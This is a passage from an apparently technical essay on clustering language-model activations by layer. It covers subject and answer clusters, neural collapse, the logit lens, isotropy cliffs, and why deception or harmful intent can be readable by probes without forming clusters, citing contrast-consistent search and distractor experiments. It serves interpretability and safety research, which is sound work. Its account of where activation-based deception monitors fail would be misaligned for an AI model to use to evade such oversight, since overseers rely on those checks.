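| *Z* = 0 | 70 clusters, ARI 0.28 | 110 clusters, ARI 0.72 | 69 clusters, ARI 0.35 |
| *Z* = 1.6 (default) | 34 clusters, ARI 0.15 | 77 clusters, ARI 0.82 | 34 clusters, ARI 0.23 |
| *Z* = 4 | 13 clusters, ARI 0.02 | 57 clusters, ARI 0.81 | 17 clusters, ARI 0.05 |

(The zero-shot value at the default setting is lower than the 0.25 or so in the paper's layer-by-layer curves, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

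At *Z* = 4, one zero-shot cluster contained prompts from 47 subjects. Abstract algebra, formal logic and moral scenarios were among the few subjects that still had their own cluster. The moral scenarios questions in this exam all follow one fixed template, so they may cluster more because of their wording than their ethical content. Without examples, then, topic only weakly affects the distances between prompts, and a researcher could make the subject clusters appear or disappear by changing *Z* alone.

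### How much of this is shared wording

The five-shot result has a serious weakness because the early subject clusters could be groups of prompts that repeat the same text. The examples came from a part of the exam that has only five solved questions per subject. If a five-shot prompt uses each of them once, all prompts on a subject contain the same five examples and differ only in the order of those examples and in the final question. If the questions are about equally long, about five-sixths of the question text in each prompt is the same.

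A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an early attention head simply averages over the whole prompt, all questions have the same length, and questions on the same subject are no more alike than any others. Let *D* be the average squared distance between the vectors of two questions. Five-sixths of a prompt's vector then comes from the examples and one-sixth from the final question. An average of five questions varies only a fifth as much as a single one, so the expected squared distances are:

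same five examples: (1/6)² × *D* = *D*/36

different examples: (5/6)² × *D*/5 + (1/6)² × *D* = *D*/6

The squared distance between prompts with the same examples would be one sixth as large, even though the model had not identified anything about their subjects. Real attention does not weight all tokens equally, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

In a conference presentation of the study, Doimo and colleagues show a two-shot prompt that opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra. If all few-shot prompts began this way, prompts on the same subject shared a line naming it as well as their examples. The presentation doesn't show a zero-shot prompt. If the zero-shot prompts had the same first line, naming the subject was not enough to produce clean clusters.

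Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a control for shared text. The appendix repeats the experiment on about 6,700 questions from other sources, covering ten science and business subjects and a reading test, and again finds an ARI above 0.8 in the early layers with few-shot prompts. But it doesn't describe how the researchers chose the examples for those prompts, so the repeated experiment can't show whether shared text explains the high ARI.

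Some results fit the wording explanation well. With five examples, Llama-2-7B reached an ARI of 0.76, although it answered only 46 percent of the questions correctly. Llama-3-70B answered 78 percent correctly and reached 0.72 at most. If the clusters reflected an understanding of the subjects, one might expect the more accurate model to have better clusters. This comparison is only suggestive, because recognising a chemistry question is much easier than answering it.

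Other results are harder to explain by repeated examples alone. In the one-shot condition, each prompt contains one of five examples, so grouping by shared example would give five groups for each of the 57 subjects, or 285 groups. Doimo and colleagues report 60 to 70 clusters in the first half of Llama-3-8B when the prompt contains examples, which is close to the number of subjects. Either a line naming the subject or a real grouping by topic could produce that number. The groups that share an example would also have only about 30 prompts each, which may be too few for a density estimate that uses 16 neighbours.

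The best evidence that the clusters reflect some meaning is that related subjects form families. The clusters for anatomy and virology prompts, for example, lie near each other even though they have no prompts in common. But shared vocabulary could also explain this. Early layers already place related words close together, as the BERT clusters showed, so averaging over a prompt's words would put medical prompts near biological ones even before the model had computed the meaning of any question.

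This would also reconcile the two studies behind the common summary. Early layers could group single words by form and usual meaning, and whole prompts by topic, because a prompt's topic comes largely from the usual meanings of its words. To test this, researchers could draw the examples from other subjects, remove the line that names the subject, or use a pool so large that no two prompts share an example. If the clusters remained after all three changes, shared wording could not be the cause.

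Fixed templates would cause the same problem in a search for harmful requests. If the harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, and each dataset had its own standard phrasing, clustering at an early layer could separate them perfectly by phrasing alone.

### Clusters by answer in the second half

After the middle of the network, the clusters match subjects less closely, and in the fine-tuned models most prompts fall into four or five large clusters, each dominated by one answer letter. These clusters hold more than 70 percent of the prompts in Llama-3-8B between layers 20 and 30, more than 90 percent in Llama-3-70B between layers 45 and 75, and more than 65 percent in Mistral between layers 21 and 30. The ARI with the answer letters is about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, 0.45 in Llama-3-70B and 0.2 in Mistral.

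Those values seem low for clusters in which a single letter makes up more than 90 percent of the prompts in the two smaller models, and more than 70 percent in the largest. The likely explanation is that the main text compares the clusters with the correct answers, and the models often choose a wrong one. Suppose a clustering sorted every prompt exactly by the letter the model chose. If the four letters were equally common and the errors were evenly spread, a model with accuracy *a* would get:

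ARI = ((4*a* − 1) / 3)²

A model that guesses has an accuracy of 0.25 and scores 0, while a perfect model scores 1. The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Doimo and colleagues report.

| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy | ARI if clusters followed the model's own answers exactly | Measured ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.5% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.24 | 0.2 |

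On this reading, the late clusters follow the model's answers, right or wrong, about as closely as the scores allow. However, one caption in the appendix describes the labels as the model's own predictions. If these scores also used those predictions as labels, the match would be much looser than the table suggests.

With few-shot prompting, using five examples, Llama-3-8B answered about 65 percent of the questions correctly, the same as after fine-tuning, but unlike the fine-tuned model it formed hardly any answer clusters. One cluster held 70 percent of the prompts in the last layers, and the ARI stayed below 0.05. Mistral behaved similarly. The answer must be recoverable from the last layers, since the model goes on to produce it, but it did not dominate how the prompts clustered.

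Doimo and colleagues explain this by how the model chooses its output. A vector only has to lie on the correct side of a boundary to produce the right letter. If many vectors lie just beside that boundary, the density doesn't dip between one answer and the next. As the model becomes more confident, the vectors move away from the boundary and separate density peaks appear.

Under few-shot prompting, clear answer clusters appeared only in the 70-billion-parameter models. In Llama-3-70B, about 80 percent of the prompts formed five large clusters between layers 40 and 77, with an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40. Llama-2-70B showed a weaker version of this pattern. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B did not keep its answer clusters, and its ARI fell from 0.3 to 0.05 over successive layers.

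Fine-tuning also changed the second half of the network more than the first. Doimo and colleagues compared each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after it. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral, the share of neighbours that stayed the same dropped from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. Subject clusters in the first half remained much as they were in the original model. Further training can therefore change which clusters a researcher finds.

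### The peak in intrinsic dimension

The clusters switch from following subjects to following answers at about the depth where the activations have the highest intrinsic dimension. In Llama-3-8B, the intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 in the fine-tuned model. The number of few-shot clusters dropped at the same depth, from between 60 and 70 to between 10 and 20.

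This is useful because a researcher can measure intrinsic dimension without labels. *Emergence of a high-dimensional abstraction phase in language transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2025) found such a peak in language models. Doimo and colleagues describe that work as showing that the peak marks a transition from surface properties of the text to syntactic and semantic ones. The peak might therefore seem a natural place to look for clusters based on meaning.

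This might not work, because a high intrinsic dimension means that the activations vary in many independent ways, so any single property probably accounts for a smaller share of the distance between them. The clusters in such a layer might not clearly match any property, even if a probe could detect many of them.

Density-based methods also become more sensitive to errors in radius as the dimension rises, because they estimate density using the volume of a ball, which is proportional to the radius raised to the power of the dimension. If the estimated radius is 10 percent too large, the volume is about 1.5 times too large in 4 dimensions and more than 7 times too large in 21. At its peak, the fine-tuned model's dimension is just beyond the range in which such density estimates are known to be reliable.

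In the exam experiment, the clusters followed meaning well before the peak. The five-shot subject clusters were clearest at layer 3 or 4, a dozen layers earlier. Llama-2-7B had no peak, yet its clusters went through the same two phases. So the peak often accompanies the change between phases, but the change can happen without it.

The pattern differs again in image models. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) examined several, including two older image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG19, and iGPT, a transformer trained to generate images. In the layers where the intrinsic dimension falls, neighbouring images increasingly belong to the same class. In iGPT, this happens between blocks 10 and 20. In AlexNet and VGG19, separate density peaks develop only near the end of the network, whereas those for the exam prompts formed near the beginning.

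The groups that people recognise as meaningful can appear in layers before a peak, as with exam subjects, or after one, as with classes of images. Researchers can't use a peak to predict what the groups will be about, but it is worth clustering the layers on both sides of it because they may group the data differently.

### Why a good embedding layer may be a poor clustering layer

Practical tests of embeddings, here meaning vectors that summarise whole texts, also support using the middle layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 such tasks and found that intermediate layers often did better than the last one. This is a good reason not to use the last layer by default, and the fine-tuned exam models show how strongly the upcoming output can reorganise that layer's activations.

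The result is less informative about which intermediate layer to cluster. A score averaged over many tasks can be highest at a layer that does fairly well on all of them, even if topic is clearest in a much lower layer and word sense in a higher one. When a task trains a classifier on the vectors, a high score shows only that the classifier can recover a property from them. Clustering may still group the texts by language, template or length.

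## Late layers: clusters by the output the model is about to give

In a model that predicts the next token, the only direct use of the vector after the last layer is to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Texts that call for the same continuation need similar scores, so their final vectors may lie close together even if the texts have nothing else in common.

### How the scores shape the final vector

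The model stores one fixed output vector for each token in its vocabulary. It rescales the last activation, as *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes, and then scores each token *c*:

score(*c*) = *w*(*c*) · *h*

probability(*c*) = exp(score(*c*)) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Here *h* is the rescaled activation and *w*(*c*) is the output vector of token *c*. Their dot product is large when they point in similar directions.

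A simplified example uses four of the eight texts from the first section and vectors with only two coordinates. The output vector for "of" is (1, 0), the one for the full stop is (−1, 0), and the second coordinate of *h* represents which kind of bank the text is about.

| Text | *h* | Score of "of" | Score of full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the left bank | (3, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| a statement by the central bank | (3, −1) | 3 | −3 |
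| they dragged the boat up the bank | (−3, 1) | −3 | 3 |
| she paid the cheque into the bank | (−3, −1) | −3 | 3 |

If these were the only two tokens, the model would give the correct one a probability of 99.8 percent each time. The squared distance is 4 between the left bank and the central bank, and 36 between the two river banks. Ward's method, set to produce two clusters, groups the texts by next token.

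But the second coordinate affects neither score. If its values were 5 and −5 instead of 1 and −1, the predictions would stay the same, the left bank and the central bank would be 100 apart, and the clusters would follow meaning. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of output vectors, so almost any change to *h* alters some scores, but these may belong to tokens that have no realistic chance of coming next. The formula allows output clusters but doesn't require them. Whether they form depends on what training does with differences that aren't needed for the prediction.

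### Neural collapse, and why language models stop short of it

In image classifiers, long training removes most of the differences within a class, an effect that Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. When training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors, the final vectors of all images in a class move towards their average. The class averages end up equally far apart, and each one lines up with the output vector of its class. The classifier then in effect picks the class with the nearest average. Clustering such a layer would return the classes almost perfectly and nothing else.

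Language models train under much less favourable conditions. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that there are far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, training stops early, and the same context can have several continuations. For example, over half the texts in TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, begin with "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of those continue with a comma.

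Wu and Papyan trained a few hundred models on these stories, with up to 205 million parameters and a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. They put two contexts in the same class if the same token followed both. Larger and longer-trained models had tighter classes, and their predictions agreed more often with the nearest class average. However, the class averages did not align with the output vectors, so the collapse was only partial.

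The tightening of clusters is less certain than the agreement with the nearest class average. Wu and Papyan divide the spread within two classes by the fourth power of the distance between their averages. Since spread is a squared distance, doubling the length of every vector would cut the score to a quarter without changing the shape of the clusters. They also report that the class averages grow longer with model width and training, which would lower the score on its own. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure of this type produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the same work. Agreement with the nearest average does not depend on the overall length of the vectors, so it is better evidence of some movement towards output clusters.

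Abrahao measured 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text. The method labels each activation in the second-to-last layer with the token that came next and splits the variance into three parts:

total = spread among contexts with the same next token + differences between tokens in one category + differences between categories

The categories are ten groups of next tokens, which k-means formed from the class averages. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91 percent of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. The exception, GPT-2 XL, had 69 percent, and its class averages lie almost on one line. Sorting the activations by next token would leave most of the squared distance inside the groups, so Ward's method or k-means may find a different grouping.

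These figures somewhat understate how strongly activations cluster by the model's prediction, because the labels come from the text rather than the model's output. For example, the model may give "of" and a full stop equal probability in two contexts. If the text continues with "of" in one and a full stop in the other, the contexts get different labels even though the model's output is the same.

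In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) predict that the vectors of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge on the same direction, even if the tokens have different probabilities. Suppose "of" follows one context 90% of the time and a full stop follows it 10% of the time, and these proportions are reversed for another context. The two contexts' vectors should end up pointing almost the same way, with a comparatively small component carrying the difference in probability. Clustering by direction would then group them together, although their most likely next tokens differ. The theory assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training continues until the loss can fall no further. The main test used a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens, so it is unclear how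 much of this applies to a full-size model.

Abrahao also proves that a group of contexts with different predictions cannot shrink to a point. If two contexts had identical final vectors, the model would have to give them identical probabilities. Take the contexts in which either "of" or a full stop comes next, and let *q* be the probability of "of" in a given context. Then

spread ≥ 16 × *m* × (1 − *m*) × *I* / *R*²

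where *m* is the average of *q*, *I* is the information that the context carries about which of the two tokens follows, and *R* is an upper limit on the distance between the two output vectors. If *q* is 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the rest, *m* is 0.5, *I* is 0.37 and the spread is at least about 1.5/*R*². The proof covers categories of two tokens. It also leaves the largest part of the variance unexplained, because it says nothing about contexts with the same next token and the same probabilities. Abrahao's explanation for that part is that the model stores other information about the context there.

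More training tightens the clusters in small artificial languages. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on 800 inputs such as "dark red, small circle", each with one of eight labels such as "red circle". Early in training, red circles lay closer to red squares than to blue squares. After thousands of passes through the data, the larger models had moved towards grouping inputs by label alone. The label had the strongest influence near the output, while grouping by shared colour or shape could remain visible in lower layers.

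Language models usually train on their data only once or a few times, so they may never reach the later stage. Abrahao found that output clusters in the Pythia models became less clear after early training, then clearer again in four of the six sizes tested. Differences between the ten categories accounted for 15 to 21 percent of the variance within the first thousand training steps, and that share fell to about 6 percent before the later rise.

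One of Abrahao's checks is useful for any clustering experiment. K-means groups of next tokens had seemed hundreds of times better separated than random groups. When Abrahao replaced the activations with random points that had the same overall covariance but no linguistic structure, k-means produced almost the same separation, within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. The comparison is strict, because real categories also shape the covariance, but it shows that k-means can produce apparently well-separated groups from data that contains none.

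### A masked-word model returns to the input

So far, the output has been the next token. A model trained for a different task has a different output, and its late layers change accordingly. In a classic comparison, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), Voita, Sennrich and Titov trained transformers of the same design to predict the next word, fill in masked words, or translate. They clustered the vectors at each layer with k-means and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about the input token. In the next-word model, this information declined with depth, while information about the coming token grew. In the masked-word model, it declined at first, as the vectors took in context, then partly returned in the top layers.

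BERT's training procedure suggests why. It selects 15 percent of the tokens for prediction, replaces 80 percent of these with a mask symbol and 10 percent with a random token, and leaves the other 10 percent unchanged. An ordinary word at a selected position is therefore the correct answer about half the time, and the rest of the sentence usually shows whether it fits. If it does, the best output is the word itself.

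In a masked-word model, the four occurrences of "bank" might therefore move closer together again near the top, whatever comes after them. This could also explain why capitalisation and position at the start of a sentence became more prominent in the last layers when Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's representations. The model needs information about the capital letter in its final vector to reproduce "Bank" rather than "bank". Clusters in BERT's top layers are thus poor evidence about those in a chatbot's top layers.

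Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found another similarity between the two ends of BERT. In four small versions of the model, they needed the fewest features to describe activations at the embedding, followed by the final layers. They suggest that the last layers keep only what the prediction needs. The same pattern would appear if those layers partly returned to representing the identity of one token, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

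He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to newer models, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. They fitted a linear regression to each layer's vectors to predict the next token. The unexplained share of the variance fell by roughly the same factor at every layer. When they used the same vectors to predict the current token, the fit got worse with depth, as in the next-word model of 2019. In BERT and RoBERTa, the unexplained share fell by a roughly constant factor for masked tokens, with some noise, but not for next tokens.

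However, He and Su's regression predicts a token's number in the vocabulary, so an error of one counts as tiny even if the neighbouring tokens are unrelated. Each layer of GPT-1 also reduced the unexplained share by only about 0.7 percent. The direction of the change supports the 2019 result, but the steady rate is weak evidence that predictions, let alone clusters, form evenly across the layers. Information about the current token also remains, since a single token could still activate most SAE features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

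### When a prediction becomes readable

The logit lens applies the model's output vectors to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) gives the usual procedure, which is to compute the probabilities from the activation at each layer and record

error = −log(probability of the true next token)

The error drops at roughly the layer where the model forms its prediction. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) applied the lens to GPT-2. The correct token typically appeared around the middle layers, though some easy words were already correct in early layers. Later layers raised the correct token's probability.

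The logit lens can make a prediction seem to form later than it does, because an earlier layer may represent the prediction in directions that the output vectors don't capture. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this by training a linear map for each layer that converts its activations into the form the last layer uses. It usually gives better predictions from early layers. But because the map is trained, a good result shows only that the prediction can be recovered from the activations, as with a probe, not that it dominates the distances between them.

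Translation is probably most needed near the end. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* measured the angle between each activation and the next. Most middle layers changed the direction only slightly, but the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. The last layer and the one before it may therefore give different clusters, so it is worth checking both before describing what "late layers" do.

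### Answer clusters that appear within one layer

*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on when output clusters form. The researchers gave five models questions from four multiple-choice tests, in four prompt layouts, with zero, two or four solved examples. Like Doimo and colleagues, they used the vector of the prompt's last token at each layer.

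At one point in each model, consecutive layers became less similar, a prompt's nearest neighbours began to share its answer, and isotropy usually fell. Isotropy measures how evenly the activations vary in all directions, so a fall means that more of the variance lies along a few directions. Coskun and colleagues call the sudden drop an isotropy cliff.

They then ran k-means with four clusters on either side of the jump. The table gives the ARI between the clusters and the correct answers on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with four solved examples in the prompt. The relative depth is that of the layer after the jump.

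| Model | Number of layers | Jump between layers | Relative depth | ARI before | ARI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 and 17 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 14 and 15 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 18 and 19 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 and 24 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 26 and 27 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

In three of the five models, the answer clusters appear just past the middle. These depths overlap with the range where BERT Large grouped nouns best by sense, 0.58 to 0.71, so a researcher who clusters a layer at 60 percent depth looking for meaning may find the model's answers instead. "Late" in the common summary can only mean late relative to when the prediction forms, which may happen with almost half the layers remaining.

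Coskun and colleagues chose each pair of layers by looking for the largest change in the curves, so the table shows each model where it changes most abruptly. Mistral and Qwen2.5-3B also had several smaller shifts. The clusters still overlap after the jump. The silhouette score, which is 1 for well-separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, rose only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

The clusters follow the model's upcoming answer more closely than the correct answer. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the clusters in Qwen3-8B had an ARI of 0.94 with the model's own answers and 0.65 with the correct ones. Qwen3-8B was 85.6 percent accurate, and the formula in the previous section also gives 0.65 for clusters that exactly follow the answers of a model with that accuracy. In the other four models, the clusters also matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, though less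 closely than in Qwen3-8B.

The logit lens can miss output clusters that k-means finds. In Qwen2.5-3B, the clusters formed before the logit lens could recover the answer. On OpenBookQA, the ARI between the clusters and the model's answers rose from 0.11 to 0.58, while the logit lens's accuracy rose only from 27 to 35 percent, not far above guessing. The model had begun to separate the prompts by answer, but mostly in directions that its output vectors did not yet capture.

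These results seem to conflict with those of Doimo and colleagues, who found hardly any answer clusters in Llama-3-8B when the prompts contained five solved examples. Easier questions probably explain part of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B answers about 87 percent of the ARC-Easy questions correctly in this setting, against 65 percent for Llama-3-8B on the harder exam. The algorithm also matters, because k-means with four centres can cut one continuous cloud into parts that match the answer letters, whereas the density-based method would leave it whole. Running both methods on the same activations would show how much each factor contributes.

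Difficulty also mattered within the study by Coskun and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a much harder test on which no model scored above 52 percent, isotropy rose slightly at the chosen layers in nearly every setting. Across all tests, a steeper drop in isotropy went with higher accuracy (the rank correlation between the change and accuracy was −0.84) and with neighbours that shared an answer more often. Some of that correlation may reflect the contrast between easy and hard tests, but it suggests that answer clusters form clearly when the model strongly favours one option and may be faint or absent when it doesn't.

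### Removing the directions that separate the answers

To test whether the cliff affects the model's answers, Coskun and colleagues calculated the ten directions along which the activations for 4,000 OpenBookQA prompts varied most. They removed these directions from the activations of about 1,000 other prompts at one layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured the model's accuracy.

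| Model | Normal accuracy | Removed just before the jump | Removed just after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 69% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 57% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 69% | 62% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79% | 77% | 41% |

Removing the directions that produce the clusters, just after the jump, also reduced the ARI at that layer to about zero in every model. So these directions carry information that most of these models need for the answer.

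Coskun and colleagues conclude that the fall in isotropy is itself causally important, but their experiment doesn't isolate it. After the jump, the ten directions hold more of the variance (63 percent in Qwen3-8B, up from 38), and they probably include the ones that distinguish the answer letters. Removing them therefore raises isotropy and deletes the answer at the same time. Strengthening the ten directions just after the jump lowered isotropy further but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, which suggests that isotropy isn't the cause. A better control would remove directions that hold as much variance but don't separate the answers.

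Qwen3-8B lost only 3 points of accuracy, although its clusters disappeared as completely as the others. They formed again around layer 28. Coskun and colleagues do not establish why. Later attention heads may have copied the answer again from other tokens in the prompt, or the model may have rebuilt it from the smaller directions that remained. Either way, a cluster at one layer can reflect a decision that the model also holds elsewhere.

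### What answer letters can and cannot represent

Output clusters are unusually easy to find with multiple-choice questions because the output is one of a few letters, so the researcher knows how many clusters to request, and the letters are unrelated to the question's subject. In ordinary text, the next token can be any of tens of thousands, and many contexts allow several. Abrahao found that most of the variance near the output in ordinary text is among contexts with the same next token.

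Even in these tests, "output" could mean two things. A cluster for the letter B might contain prompts for which the model is about to write "B", or prompts for which it has selected the second option but not yet its label. Coskun and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), who found that when the options are labeled with unusual symbols, models settle on the answer only in later layers. This suggests that choosing an option and preparing its label can be separate steps. Researchers could test which of the two the clusters follow by exchanging the labels A and B while keeping the options in the same order. Prompts would change clusters if the clusters follow the label, and stay where they are if the clusters follow the position of the chosen option.

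Free-form answers pose a further problem because a final vector needs to specify only the next token, which may be a small part of the reply. Two replies that both begin with "The" can have opposite meanings. Output clusters are more likely to be informative when the opening words establish the kind of reply, as they often do when a chatbot refuses a request.

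## Why a concept can be present in a layer without forming clusters

The usual case for clustering the middle layers has three premises:

1. The concepts that matter for safety, such as deception and harmful intent, are abstract.
2. Models represent abstract concepts in their middle layers.
3. Clustering a layer reveals what the layer represents.

If all three claims are true, researchers looking for deception should cluster the middle layers. The claim about middle layers is doubtful, because the exam prompts clustered by subject in very early layers and some models form answer clusters just past the middle. Even if that claim were right, the argument would still depend on clustering to reveal what a layer represents, and a concept can be present in a layer without forming clusters.

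A concept is recoverable from a layer if a probe trained with labels can read it from that layer's activations. It is dominant if it accounts for enough of the distance between activations to decide how they cluster. Many recoverable concepts are far from dominant. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) trained probes that read harmful intent from both early and final layers with an AUROC of about 0.9, but that score doesn't measure whether harmful requests form a cluster at either depth.

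### Two properties in one layer

Suppose every text in a sample is about either medicine or law and contains an answer that is either honest or deceptive. Topic and honesty each divide the texts in half, independently of each other. The activations vary with topic along one direction and with deception along another, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. At some layer, the average activations for the two topics are 10 apart, and those for honest and deceptive texts are 2 apart.

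K-means with two clusters searches for the split that leaves the least variance inside the clusters. When two groups of equal size have averages a distance *d* apart, each average lies *d*/2 from the overall average, so separating the groups removes this much variance per text:

variance removed = (*d*/2)² = *d*²/4

That is 25 for topic and 1 for deception, so k-means splits the texts by topic, and half the texts in each cluster are deceptive.

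A probe for deception can ignore the topic direction. Its AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive text scores higher than a random honest one:

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The distance between the topics doesn't appear in the formula.

Now suppose that a later layer shrinks the distance between the topics to 1 and leaves everything else as it was.

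| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between topics | 10 | 1 |
| Distance between deceptive and honest texts | 2 | 2 |
| Variance removed by splitting by topic | 25 | 0.25 |
| Variance removed by splitting by deception | 1 | 1 |
| What two-cluster k-means follows | topic | deception |
| ARI between clusters and deception | about 0 | about 0.47 |
| AUROC of a probe for deception | 0.92 | 0.92 |

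The representation of deception is identical in the two layers, and only the topic signal changes. A researcher who compared the layers by clustering might wrongly conclude that the model begins to represent deception at the later one.

In this example, k-means with four clusters would separate both properties at the earlier layer. But real activations vary in many ways. If ten independent yes/no properties all had larger gaps than deception, k-means would need roughly a thousand clusters (2¹⁰) to separate them before it began separating deceptive from honest texts, and the deceptive texts would be scattered across all of those clusters.

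Rare concepts are at a further disadvantage. If a share *p* of the texts is deceptive, separating them removes *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² of variance. With 1 percent deceptive texts and the same distance *d* = 2, that is 0.04 instead of 1. The distance would have to be about 10 to remove as much variance as in the balanced sample. A trained probe's AUROC doesn't depend on the share in this way, although the researcher still has to find enough deceptive examples to train it.

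The algorithm matters too. The density of two equal bell curves dips between them only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. In the example they are exactly two apart, so the density-based method of Doimo and colleagues would find a single group at the later layer. K-means has the opposite fault of cutting up data that contain no groups, as Abrahao's check showed. Cutting a plain bell curve in half, for instance, removes 64 percent of its variance. K-means would therefore abandon deception at the later layer if the activations also varied along some third direction with a standard deviation of 1.5 and no groups at all. (Cutting there removes 1.43. Cutting along the deception direction removes 1.36, slightly more than the 1 in the table because k-means places each text by its position and not by its label.)

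### Concepts a network uses can carry little variance

These unequal distances also occur outside the example. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that classifies its input by two yes/no features, one easy to compute and one hard. The network classifies both linearly from its second-to-last layer, yet the easy feature explains over 50 percent of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5 percent. Most units that carry information about the hard feature respond more strongly to the easy one.

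An earlier study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), notes that many standard methods of analysis favour features with high variance, whether or not researchers intend it. The title lists some of the reasons one feature has more variance than another. If recognising deception takes more computation than recognising a topic, deception could have little influence on the clusters at any layer, even those where the model uses it. This is a conjecture, since neither study measured deception, but it suggests that clustering may tend to miss the concepts of most interest for safety.

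### A search for beliefs that found random words

The main empirical test comes from research on reading a language model's beliefs from its activations. This would let researchers detect when a model gives an answer that it represents as false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

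CCS starts with contrast pairs. The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and collects the activations of both versions at one layer. The next step subtracts the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Without this step, the largest difference within each pair would simply be the answer word. CCS then looks for a direction that turns activations into probabilities of being true, and trains it to minimise

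loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when at least one is close to zero, which rules out a probe that always returns 0.5. The hope was that few properties other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can reach the formula's lowest possible loss. For example, if *p*(yes) is 1 and *p*(no) is 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others, both terms are zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express such a rule or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

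They compared CCS with two simpler methods that work on the difference between the activations in each pair. One was k-means with two clusters. The other used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, then divided the pairs by which side of the midpoint they fell on. The three models were T5-11B, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters). In Chinchilla, they used layer 30 of 80, a relative depth of 0.38.

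In one experiment, researchers tested whether unsupervised methods could classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The methods classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but in Chinchilla their accuracy on the altered prompts fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. K-means and PCA had instead separated the prompts by the added word. Many of the CCS probes did so perfectly, and which ones did depended only on their random initialization.

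In another, more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The unsupervised methods mostly recovered Alice's opinion and failed to classify the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the activations may represent something simpler than her opinion, such as whether the word she uses matches the answer at the end of the prompt.

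The researchers repeated the Alice experiment at several depths in Chinchilla, and the methods predicted Alice's view at all of them. This is evidence against the idea that truth becomes dominant at some depth, but the test covers one distraction in one model, and the prompt states Alice's opinion shortly before the point where they collected the activations.

The distraction did not always produce the most variable direction. When the question was about the topic of an encyclopedia text, the most variable direction in Chinchilla separated the correct answers and the second separated the added words, so k-means and PCA did well. The instruction-tuned T5 was also more resistant to distraction, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion five times to get a clear effect. On the topic task in the ordinary T5-11B, all the unsupervised methods performed at about chance, but a supervised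 probe could solve the task. Farquhar and colleagues report that probe's accuracy on its own training data, which may overstate how well it works. Even so, one would expect these results if the concept is recoverable but not dominant.

### Why a word in both halves of a pair doesn't cancel

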